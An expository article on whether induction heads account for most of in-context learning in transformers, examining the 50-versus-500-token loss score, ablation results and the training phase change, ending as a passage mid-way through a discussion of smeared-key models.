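# Induction heads' share of in-context learning, measured by per-token loss

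## Induction heads and the claim that they explain in-context learning

Induction heads are small components of transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later text generators. They continue patterns that have already appeared in a text. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a passage, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" when "Mr" appears again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021. A year later they proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that language models show as a text goes on. The proposal comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

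The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning requires a way to measure in-context learning. The measure used here is per-token loss.

### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. For example, if the text so far ends in "Mr", the next token is "Dursley", and the model gave "Dursley" a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. If the probability had been 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7 nats. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave the correct token a probability of 1.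 Because the loss is logarithmic, a loss one nat lower always means a probability about 2.7 times as high.

The model represents each position in the text with a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token at that position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads that run in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

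Only attention heads move information between positions; MLP layers process each position separately. A head compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier position, and attends more to positions whose keys match the query better. It then reads content from the positions it attends to and writes a version of it into the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which introduced induction heads, showed that these two steps are separable and can be studied apart. They used "attention-only" models, which have no MLP layers. They acknowledged that this was a drastic simplification, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

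### Two meanings of in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" covers two different things. Brown and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3, used it for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, and the model tries to do the next one. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) looked instead at the loss at different positions in ordinary text. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on, and the fall in loss shows how much it uses that earlier text.

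*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which put forward the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning, defines in-context learning as the fall in loss over the course of a text. This is the more general definition and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but the paper acknowledges that an average over all kinds of text does not isolate any particular behaviour. It summarises the fall with an in-context learning score, which compares the average loss at token 50 with the average loss at token 500.

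In-context learning can mean that loss falls over the course of the context, or that a model learns a task from a few examples. The two were expected to go together on average, and perhaps they do, but they can depend on different parts of the same model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing induction heads hurt the in-context learning score, which measures the fall in loss, more than removing function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more. So a result about induction heads and falling loss can't be applied to few-shot learning without further evidence.

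### How the circuit works

When a text contains "Mr Dursley" and reaches "Mr" again some sentences later, two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley". This example treats "Dursley" as one token. In practice the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, may split such a name into pieces, and the circuit then copies it piece by piece.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies over which token is there. After it runs, the vector at "Dursley" encodes both the current token, "Dursley", and the previous one, "Mr".

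The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Mr" it forms a query that amounts to "Mr" and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. Each key describes the token one step back, using information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key that matches "Mr" is at "Dursley". The head attends there, copies the token, and raises the logit of "Dursley". The token "Dursley" at that position affects only what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that if the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

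This procedure doesn't depend on the tokens being "Mr" and "Dursley". Unlike a stored table of which words tend to follow which, an induction head works on names that did not appear in training, and even on strings of random tokens. The name comes from inductive reasoning, since the head predicts that B will follow A because it did before.

The account has some independent support from a test that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group trained two-layer attention-only models and replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match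 on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description thus covers most, but not all, of what an induction head contributed in those models.

Models can also build the circuit in another way, still using two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of heads that work by position. At the second "Mr", an earlier head finds the first "Mr" and copies its location, and the induction head shifts that location forward by one and attends there. This requires a model that writes positions into its vectors, which their own models did not do.

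### Why one layer is not enough

An attention head scores an earlier position using the token there and the current token. In a one-layer model no previous head has run, so the vector at "Dursley" represents "Dursley" but not the "Mr" before it. A head at a later "Mr" therefore cannot use the earlier "Mr" to find "Dursley".

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied. But each head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current token based on training statistics, whether or not they followed it earlier in the text. The same limitation causes odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

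*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this point. The task is to output, for each position, the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. For a one-layer transformer to solve this on every input of length n, the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

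The proof shows that a one-layer transformer that solved the task could be used to encode k arbitrary bits in a short message. The input sequence has a symbol before each bit, a question mark before one and a zero before the others, and ends with another question mark. The model must then return the bit that followed the earlier question mark. With only one layer, each head's output at the last position separates into a part that depends on the bits and a part that depends on where the earlier question mark is. Someone who knew only the bits could therefore summarize their part in a few rounded numbers per head. Because the question mark could precede any of the bits, those numbers must hold all k bits, and a small model has too few of them to do so. Adding an MLP layer after the attention would not help, because the theorem already allows any computation at that stage.

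The bound as proved does not rule out induction in a one-layer model the size of the small models Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models had 12 heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Twelve times 768 is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before counting the bits of precision. Olsson and colleagues found in training that their one-layer models never formed induction heads. The theorem makes this result unsurprising but doesn't fully explain it.

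### The two tests

Researchers can identify the circuit from the parameters of a small attention-only model, but this is much harder in a large model with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior. They give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and check the head for two properties.

The **prefix-matching** test uses a start token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times, excluding the most and least common tokens. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token induction would attend to, which is the one that followed the current token in an earlier repeat.

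The **copying** score measures how much of the head's direct increase to the logits goes to the token it attends to, relative to the other tokens in the sample. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Random tokens matter because they make ordinary knowledge of language useless. On normal prose, a head that only attends to plausible continuations could be mistaken for an induction head. Both tests are needed because some of the larger models contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, and these do not count as induction heads. The scores form a continuum, though Olsson and colleagues report a clear group of heads well above chance. In small attention-only models, the scores agree well with measures taken from the weights.

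Induction heads also appear in models other than Anthropic's. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates, mostly in the middle and later layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies induction heads in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and reports that removing them ruined or badly damaged the models' predictions on synthetic sequences.

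The definition of an induction head does not establish how much such heads matter on ordinary text, where exact repetition is only part of what makes later tokens easier to predict.

### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads might account for more than half of all in-context learning in large transformer models, though they describe their evidence as preliminary and indirect. They also hypothesize that large models contain circuits with the same or a similar mechanism that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A head might, for example, find the English counterpart of a French word and use what followed it to predict the next French word. Without this looser matching, it would be hard to see how copying could account for most of the fall in loss.

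Olsson et al. (2022) studied 34 transformers: small models with one to six layers, some attention-only and some with MLP layers; "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters; and a few models with a modified design. For each size class, they separately assessed the claims that induction heads contribute *some* and the *majority* of in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning and that they contribute the majority of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both as strong and causal, since each head could be removed to measure the change in the in-context learning score, and the circuit was understood from its parameters. For small models with MLP layers, the evidence is still strong and causal for some contribution but only medium for a majority,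 because heads and MLP layers interact and the effect of removing a head is no longer a simple measure of its importance. For large models, the evidence for both claims is rated medium, with correlation and the mechanism supporting some contribution but only correlation supporting a majority.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes six arguments and grades them separately. Its main hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and only one argument for this gets a grade of "medium". That argument is that induction heads appear in the same short period of early training in which the in-context learning score jumps. The paper grades an experiment with a modified architecture as weak evidence. It treats the heads' more abstract abilities only as a sign of plausibility, and the similarity between small and large models as an analogy. The other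 two arguments, removing heads and explaining the mechanism, get no grade for this hypothesis. Removing every head in turn required too much computation at full scale.

Even the co-occurrence is less clear in the large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots from all of training, compared with 200 for each small model. They also suggest that models may be learning in that period to make heads in different layers work together in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. A rating of "medium" seems a little generous for a claim about a share that nobody had measured directly in a large model.

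Later authors have not always kept the qualifications. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) calls it "well known" that in-context learning emerges in transformers because of induction heads. The paper is a theoretical study of how few layers a transformer needs for induction on Markov chains (random sequences in which the last few symbols set the odds for the next). Its results concern which circuits a transformer can represent, and they do not establish how much of the fall in loss those circuits produce in a trained language model.

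## The in-context learning score and what it leaves out

Most claims about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning rest on the in-context learning score, a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text minus its average loss at the 500th. A higher score means the loss fell further between those two points. The score is convenient, but it records only the difference between two points on a long curve, so it leaves out how high the loss was at either point and the shape of the rest of the curve.

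### How the score is computed

Olsson and colleagues drew 10,000 random texts from their dataset, each 512 tokens long, and ran every model on the same 10,000. They repeated this for every saved snapshot. At each position they averaged the loss over all the texts, which gives a curve of 512 values. If L(i) is the average loss at position i, then

score = L(50) − L(500).

Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, so a larger fall in loss gives a more negative number, although they use the order above elsewhere in the paper. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also put token 50 first. They call the result the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy, which they found it tracks poorly.

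Olsson and colleagues describe the choice of tokens 50 and 500 as somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token text. Token 50 is near the start, but by then a model can usually tell the language and type of document. The loss at a single position can be noisy, so *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* averages over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 instead.

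The score compares how hard the 50th and 500th tokens of a text are to predict on average. Because these are different tokens, it doesn't compare the same prediction with less and more context. Averaging over 10,000 texts evens out differences between individual words, but it can't remove any systematic difference between the openings of documents and their middles.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a stricter quantity, the "differential loss", which is the loss on a token when the model sees the previous n tokens, minus the loss on that same token when it sees only the previous n − 1. If the statistics of text were the same at every position, the sum of the differential losses from n = 50 to n = 499, with its sign reversed, would equal the score exactly. Real documents have titles, introductions and endings, so the sum and the score will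 agree only roughly.

### Loss as a function of position

Measuring loss position by position goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 1,024 tokens of context on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and plotted the loss separately for each position. For a model of fixed size, the loss was approximately proportional to the position raised to a small negative power, so each doubling of the context cut the loss by about the same percentage.

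LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. An average over all positions would have hidden where this gap appears. Olsson and colleagues think induction heads are a major reason for the gap. That is plausible, since an LSTM has no attention heads to look up an earlier token, but they ran no experiment on LSTMs.

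Some of the fall in loss comes from language itself, whatever the model, and the shape of the loss curve depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that loss followed a power law plus a constant for text, and also for video when measured frame by frame. Loss on images did not follow this pattern and was highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture.

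*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* turns this into a hypothesis about text. The entropy of the next token, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, falls as a power law of the context length towards a floor. A real model's loss is this entropy plus an excess due to the model's own errors. The score can therefore be split in two:

score = (fall in entropy between tokens 50 and 500) + (fall in the model's excess between tokens 50 and 500).

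A perfect predictor would have no excess loss, so its score would equal the drop in the text's entropy between tokens 50 and 500. A worse model could score higher if its excess loss were large at token 50 and shrank by token 500. Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text at each position, so loss can't be separated into entropy and excess in practice, but the distinction shows that a high score doesn't necessarily mean good prediction.

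Olsson and colleagues also plot the derivative of the loss with respect to the natural logarithm of the token position, because a power law with a small exponent is close to a straight line when position is on a logarithmic axis. They describe this derivative as the in-context learning gained per small percentage increase in context. One more token adds 2% to a context of 50 tokens but 0.2% to a context of 500, so a slope per token would make learning late in the context look negligible. The context doubles about 3.3 times between tokens 50 and 500, so a score of 0.4 nats is roughly 0.12 nats per doubling.

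The slope also shows why the starting token matters. Early in training, the loss largely stopped falling at around token 50, but later in training it kept falling past that point. A score that starts at token 50 therefore leaves out most of the fall that was already present early in training. Starting at token 5 would have included that fall, and the later gain would probably have looked like a smaller part of the total.

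### What 0.4 nats means

In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats before the phase change, the short period early in training when induction heads form. It then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. In one-layer models, the score stayed small throughout training.

A fall of 0.4 nats multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The geometric mean applies because the loss is an average of logarithms. For example, if the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, this probability rises from 5.0% to 7.4%. A score of 0.15 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.16.

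The factor of 1.5 may not apply to most tokens, though. A score of 0.4 could arise if four tokens in five gained nothing and the fifth gained 2 nats, which would make it more than seven times as probable. Induction heads should produce an uneven pattern like this, because they help a lot where a text repeats itself and very little elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that the tokens induction can predict dominate the score.

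The 0.4 figure also depends on the vocabulary and the texts used to measure it. It is an amount per token, and the size of a token depends on the vocabulary, which had 65,536 entries in Olsson and colleagues' models. Kaplan and colleagues expect a different vocabulary or way of splitting text to rescale the loss by an overall factor. Yin and Steinhardt measured the score on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of writing, while *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* used 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Scores are comparable within a study but mostly not across studies.

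### Nearly the same score at every size

Olsson and colleagues found that the in-context learning score barely changed with model size, although most abilities of language models improve as models grow. After the phase change, models scored about 0.4 whether they had two layers or 13 billion parameters, and the score stayed about the same with much more training.

Olsson and colleagues checked whether the differences between models were small only because the score uses tokens 50 and 500. For the larger models, they compared the loss at the last token of the full context, number 8,192, with the loss at a range of other positions. The differences remained small, and for some positions the small models did slightly better. Around token 100, small models reduced their loss a little faster than large ones did. Their explanation is that the small models were making easy gains that the large ones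 had already made.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position, and they predict best late in the text. But most of their advantage over small models arises in the first ten tokens. After that, loss falls by about the same amount between any two positions in both large and small models. The score begins at token 50, so it leaves out most of the difference between them.

Olsson and colleagues found that the score is constant across model sizes, but this holds only for the text after the opening tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models did better at all positions except the first, where there is no context to use. Larger models therefore start at the same loss as smaller ones and reach a lower loss by token 500. Their loss falls more over that span, so a score measured from the first token would not be constant.

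A large model's quick start seems to count as in-context learning on the definition used here, because the model gets more out of the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect knowledge of the world, since a model that knows more needs less information from the text. Both explanations could be true, and a score that starts at token 50 can't distinguish them.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to each model's loss by position and found larger exponents for larger models, which they took as a sign that larger models recognise patterns more quickly. This is compatible with a score that does not grow with model size, because the exponent measures a proportional fall in loss and the score measures an absolute one. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.6 to 3.2 and a large model's from 2.6 to 2.2. Both have a score of 0.4, but the small model's loss has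 fallen by 11% and the large model's by 15%. A power law through the two points has an exponent of about 0.05 for the small model and 0.07 for the large one.

Olsson and colleagues note that early in training, a model can cut its loss a lot by learning which tokens commonly follow which, while later improvements need more sophisticated methods and yield less. The same 0.4 nats is therefore probably harder to gain from a low loss than from a high one, and a large model may be using additional mechanisms to gain it. Olsson and colleagues say they can't explain why growing ability and growing difficulty should balance so exactly.

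I would not put much weight on the equal scores across model sizes as evidence for or against the claim about induction heads. The scores would be equal if the same mechanism contributed the same amount in every model, but also if large models had replaced part of that mechanism with something else and happened to reach the same score.

### How a difference misleads

When researchers remove a head or otherwise damage a model, the loss usually rises at both positions. The score then changes by the rise at token 50 minus the rise at token 500, so an equal rise at both positions leaves it unchanged, however large the rise is. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

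| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score | Rise in loss (token 50, token 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | none |
| Damaged mostly early in the text | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Damaged equally throughout | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Damaged mostly late in the text | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.2, 0.6 |

The model with losses of 3.4 and 2.8 is worse than the intact model at both positions, yet its score is 50% higher. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that the damage had improved its in-context learning. The model with losses of 3.3 and 2.9 is also worse at both positions, but its score is the same as the intact model's.

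With a loss of 3.2 nats at both token 50 and token 500, the score is zero, so by this measure the removed part was responsible for all of the model's in-context learning. But the loss has risen by only 0.2 nats at token 50 and 0.6 at token 500. The model is clearly worse, but it can still predict text. At token 500 it gives the correct token a typical probability of 4.1%, down from 7.4%.

Olsson and colleagues found that in their small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads *increased* the in-context learning score. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. For example, a model can predict "York" after "New" because it knows that "York" is a likely continuation, or it can copy "York" from an earlier "New York" in the same text. Removing a head that supplies the general knowledge makes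 the first "York" much harder to predict, while later ones are still easy to copy. Loss therefore rises more on early tokens than on late ones, which increases the score.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares models from which nothing was removed. It sets an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters against two others: a looped model, which applies some of its layers twice and so has fewer parameters, and a grown model, which starts training with four layers and reaches 36 by copying them. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model's loss fell further from early to late tokens than the ordinary model's, but it was still higher at the end of the text. The grown model's loss also fell further than the ordinary model's, but it was still slightly higher at token 500, where the score stops, and drew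 level only at around token 1,000. The grown model predicted later tokens better and had a lower loss on average, which the score doesn't capture.

The same paper plots the rise in loss at every position after removing 9% of the heads. In the ordinary model, removing function vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text, but it harmed the score less. The damage from removing function vector heads was about equal at most positions, so it mostly cancelled when the losses were subtracted, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with position and so showed up in the score. The score is therefore quite good at detecting mechanisms that help more as a text goes on, such as induction heads, but poor at measuring how much a component matters overall.

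How a model is trained can also shift the score. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones beat the largest models with 1,024-token contexts on the very first tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A model trained on long texts gives up some accuracy on early tokens to gain accuracy on later ones. One that gave up more, enough to raise its loss at token 50, would get a higher score whether or not it was a better model.

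Computing the score already requires the losses at both positions, so reporting them next to it takes little extra work and is enough to tell the rows of the table apart. Plotting the change in loss at every position would be even better.

### Three meanings of "share"

The claim that induction heads account for most of in-context learning could refer to at least three fractions, and one experiment can give very different values for them.

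The **share of the score** is the fraction of the score that is lost when the heads are removed. It fits Olsson and colleagues' definition of in-context learning most closely, but it can be negative. For the model in the table with losses of 3.4 and 2.8, removing a component raised the score from 0.4 to 0.6, so that component had a share of minus 50%. Removing most other heads also raised the score in the small attention-only models. The shares of all the heads in such a model therefore need not add up to 100%, and a share of nearly 100% for the induction heads does not mean that nothing else contributes.

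The **share of the improvement during the phase change** is the fraction of the model's gain in that period that came from the induction heads. The gain includes better prediction at early positions, which the score subtracts away, and anything besides copying that the model learned at the same time. Olsson and colleagues note that over 75% of the final score forms during the phase change, and that one might "naively" take this as the induction heads' contribution. It is an upper limit on their contribution during that window, reached only if everything that formed then was due to them. It is weaker evidence about the end of training, when other mechanisms may have taken over part of the work while the score stayed at 0.4.

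The **share of total loss** compares the rise in loss after removing the heads with the model's original loss. Of the three measures, it comes closest to measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting tokens.

The induction heads' share of in-context learning can depend heavily on how it is measured, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's losses at tokens 50 and 500 are 3.9 and 3.8 nats at the start of the phase change, and 3.5 and 3.1 at the end. Removing the induction heads then changes the losses to 3.5 and 3.4. The score, which is the difference between the two losses, falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the heads' share of the score is 75%. At token 500, the loss had fallen by 0.7 nats during the phase change, and removing the heads reverses 0.3 of that, which is a share of 43%. At token 50, the loss had fallen by 0.4, and removing the heads reverses none of it. As a fraction of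 the loss itself, the rise at token 500 from 3.1 to 3.4 is about 10%.

The last figure looks small, partly because most of what a language model learns has nothing to do with the distant context. A model that guessed uniformly among 65,536 tokens would have a loss of 11.1 nats, so training had already removed 8 nats by the time the loss reached 3.1. But lowering the loss even slightly takes a much larger model. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the number of parameters lowers a model's average loss by only about 5%. If that fit also held for the loss at token 500, which is a stretch, a model would need to have fewer than a third of the parameters for its loss to be 10% higher.

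## What changes in per-token losses when induction heads form

Most of the in-context learning score appears within a short stretch early in training, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. They place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training for a large model. In their small models, which trained on about 10 billion tokens, it came at about 1 to 3 billion. The argument that induction heads cause the jump starts with the other changes that happen at the same time.

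### The jump and the bump

During this window, the prefix-matching scores of some attention heads rise abruptly as those heads begin to attend to the token that induction would pick. The in-context learning score rises over the same period. One-layer models, which never form induction heads, show neither change.

The average loss changes too. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but in the window it falls faster for a while than it did just before. This makes a small bump in the curve, though the loss doesn't have to go up. Olsson and colleagues found no other point in training where the curve bends this way, and in the small models it is where the curve first separates from that of a one-layer model. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so a narrow new skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore implies that a large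 part of the model's predictions changed.

Olsson and colleagues chose the window based on how fast the in-context learning score was changing, so the score jumps inside it by construction. The evidence is that the prefix-matching scores and the bump also line up with the window, even though the researchers looked at neither when choosing it.

A scheduled change in training could have caused all of these changes at once. Olsson and colleagues write that the window does not correspond to any scheduled change, but they also report that the small models' learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, ramped up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. It was therefore still rising when the window opened at about 1 billion. The ramp may have affected when the jump began, but it is unlikely to explain the jump itself, because one-layer models trained in the same way had no jump.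 The small models showed the same pattern when trained on a different dataset, made up only of books.

### From 10,000 losses to a path

An average loss can't show which tokens became easier to predict, so Olsson and colleagues also recorded losses on individual tokens. They picked one random position in each of the 10,000 texts used for the score, and kept those positions the same for every model and snapshot. Each snapshot gives a list of 10,000 losses, which is a point in a space with 10,000 axes. Two models that make the same predictions land on the same point, even if their parameters are quite different.

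Data with 10,000 axes can't be plotted directly, so the next step is to compress it with a standard method, principal component analysis. The 12 small models had 200 snapshots each, giving 2,400 points. Principal component analysis subtracts the average point and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread. Each direction is a list of 10,000 weights, one per token. A snapshot's coordinate along a direction is the weighted sum of its losses, after subtracting the average. Plotting two coordinates for each snapshot and joining each model's points in order of training shows the model's path.

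The path is straight as long as losses on the same tokens keep changing in the same proportions, and it turns when some tokens stop improving or losses on others begin to change. In every plotted model with more than one layer, the path turns sharply in the same window in which the score jumps, while the one-layer model's path does not.

The plot keeps only two directions out of 10,000, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that models also move in directions it leaves out. It also can't be used to identify the mechanism behind a bend in the path, because any large change in which tokens the model predicts well would cause one.

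To pin down what changed, they built a before-and-after vector for each model. They subtracted the 10,000 losses at the start of the window from the 10,000 losses at the end, and then divided the result by its length so that only its direction remained. If L_i is the loss on token i,

d_i = L_i(end) − L_i(start), and v = d / |d|.

Suppose there are three tokens instead of 10,000, and their losses go from (4.0, 2.0, 3.0) to (1.0, 1.8, 3.6). The change is (−3.0, −0.2, +0.6). Dividing it by its length, about 3.07, gives the before-and-after vector, roughly (−0.98, −0.07, +0.20). Tokens with negative entries became easier to predict, while those with positive entries became harder. Olsson and colleagues use the vector mainly to check whether removing a head from a model undoes the phase change.

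The vector describes the whole improvement during the phase change, including at early positions, rather than the in-context learning score. Because the vector is scaled, two models that changed in the same direction have the same vector, even if one changed much more than the other.

### Dursleys and Potters

Olsson and colleagues ran models from the start and the end of the window on the opening of the first Harry Potter book and compared their per-token losses. Most of the changes were at places where a token had already appeared in the passage. The later model was better at predicting repeated sequences, but worse when a repeated token was followed by something new.

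The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the passage. The tokenizer splits it into four tokens, the last being "leys", and the loss on one "leys" falls sharply during the phase change. The singular "Dursley" has also appeared several times by then, so a head that matched only the token just before "leys" would probably find both the singular and plural endings. Predicting the plural seems to require matching several tokens, which Olsson and colleagues say many induction heads do.

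After the phase change, the model's loss goes up on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had appeared twice before, followed by "Dursley" both times, so the model now predicts the "D" that begins "Dursley". An induction head should cause exactly this mistake. The example is stronger evidence than the improvement on "Dursleys", because many kinds of learning would make a repeated name easier to predict, but few would make a new name harder to predict where an old one had been.

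Copying can lower the average loss even though it is often wrong. Suppose a model used to give the repeated continuation a probability of 0.1 and now gives it 0.5, taking the difference proportionally from all other tokens. When the text does repeat, the loss falls by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. When it doesn't, the probability of the correct token falls to five ninths of its previous value, and the loss rises by about 0.6 nats. The average loss therefore falls if the continuation repeats more than about 27% of the time.

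Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how this balance affects whether the heads form. They generated training text from the statistics of natural token pairs while controlling frequency, which is how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs, and reliability, which is how often the same second token then follows. Reliability is low when, for example, "Mrs" is nearly always followed by a new name. When reliability was only 0.1, induction heads never formed, even if the first token recurred at nine positions in ten. In their fitted model, the strength of the heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

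Olsson and colleagues present the Harry Potter passage as an anecdote to build intuition. It shows the kind of change to expect from induction heads, but not how much of the total change is of that kind.

### The 75% inference

Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms during the phase change. Their rounded figures, a score below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 after it, imply a rise of at least 0.25 nats, or about 62% of the final value. Reaching 75% requires a starting score of 0.1 or lower, which many models may have, since 0.15 is only an upper bound. On either figure, most of the score forms during the phase change.

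The next step, from "75% forms when induction heads form" to "induction heads cause 75%", is the weak one because it assumes that nothing else that changed in the window affected the score. Other changes could have raised the score, in which case the heads' share is smaller. They could also have lowered it, since a model that gets better at predicting token 50 loses score unless it improves as much at token 500. In that case, the heads could in principle account for more than the whole rise.

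Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads and the jump in in-context learning may share a cause, which is that the model learns to combine heads across layers in general. They regard this as the most compelling alternative explanation for large models. A large model has many more heads, so it has room for combinations that a small model doesn't. Above some size, these combinations might together contribute more to the jump than induction heads do. Observing the jump in more models doesn't help to decide between the explanations, because the jump would occur under either one. The observations are also not fully independent, since all models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order.

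Timing is also measured much more coarsely in the large models than the plots suggest. Olsson and colleagues saved those models at update 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time. Update 2,048 corresponds to about 2.15 billion tokens, and at the same rate the next two snapshots come at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. In the two largest models the gap is even wider because the number of tokens per update increased after update 2,048. Two events a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, or some 40 in their window, so the match in timing means much more for them.

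Even a perfect account of the window might not hold for the finished model, because the mechanisms behind a constant score can change. In later work, Yin and Steinhardt found such a change in Pythia, a family of open models with many published training snapshots. They examined eight snapshots of each of seven models, which trained for 143,000 updates. Induction heads appeared at around update 1,000, and their strength then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around update 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long after they had stopped developing. Because this result is about few-shot learning, it doesn't show that function vector heads took over part of the 0.4, but it does show that a model can acquire an important new way of using its context long after the phase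 change, without a second jump.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found something close to the "Mrs Potter" mistake under controlled conditions. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, the name mentioned once. Early in training, the models gave John a higher probability than Mary. At update 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model favored the correct name in only 32% of prompts, worse than guessing, though it later got nearly all of them right. Over the same period, its average loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 nats at update 1,000 to 2.68 at update 10,000.

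They traced part of the wrong preference to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing the output of those heads with an average from other prompts moved the model towards the right answer. One head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model directed less than 1% of its attention to that name at update 2,000. When they transplanted the corresponding head's finished parameters into early snapshots of three models, the transplant recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training eventually brings. The copying heads need not be induction heads, since the prompt contains no repeated pair. But a model that learned to copy first, and only later learned when not to, would have one mechanism during the phase change and two by the end of training, and neither the average loss nor a constant score would reveal this.

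### Smeared keys

Watching two things rise together can only go so far, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes in the key from one position earlier:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

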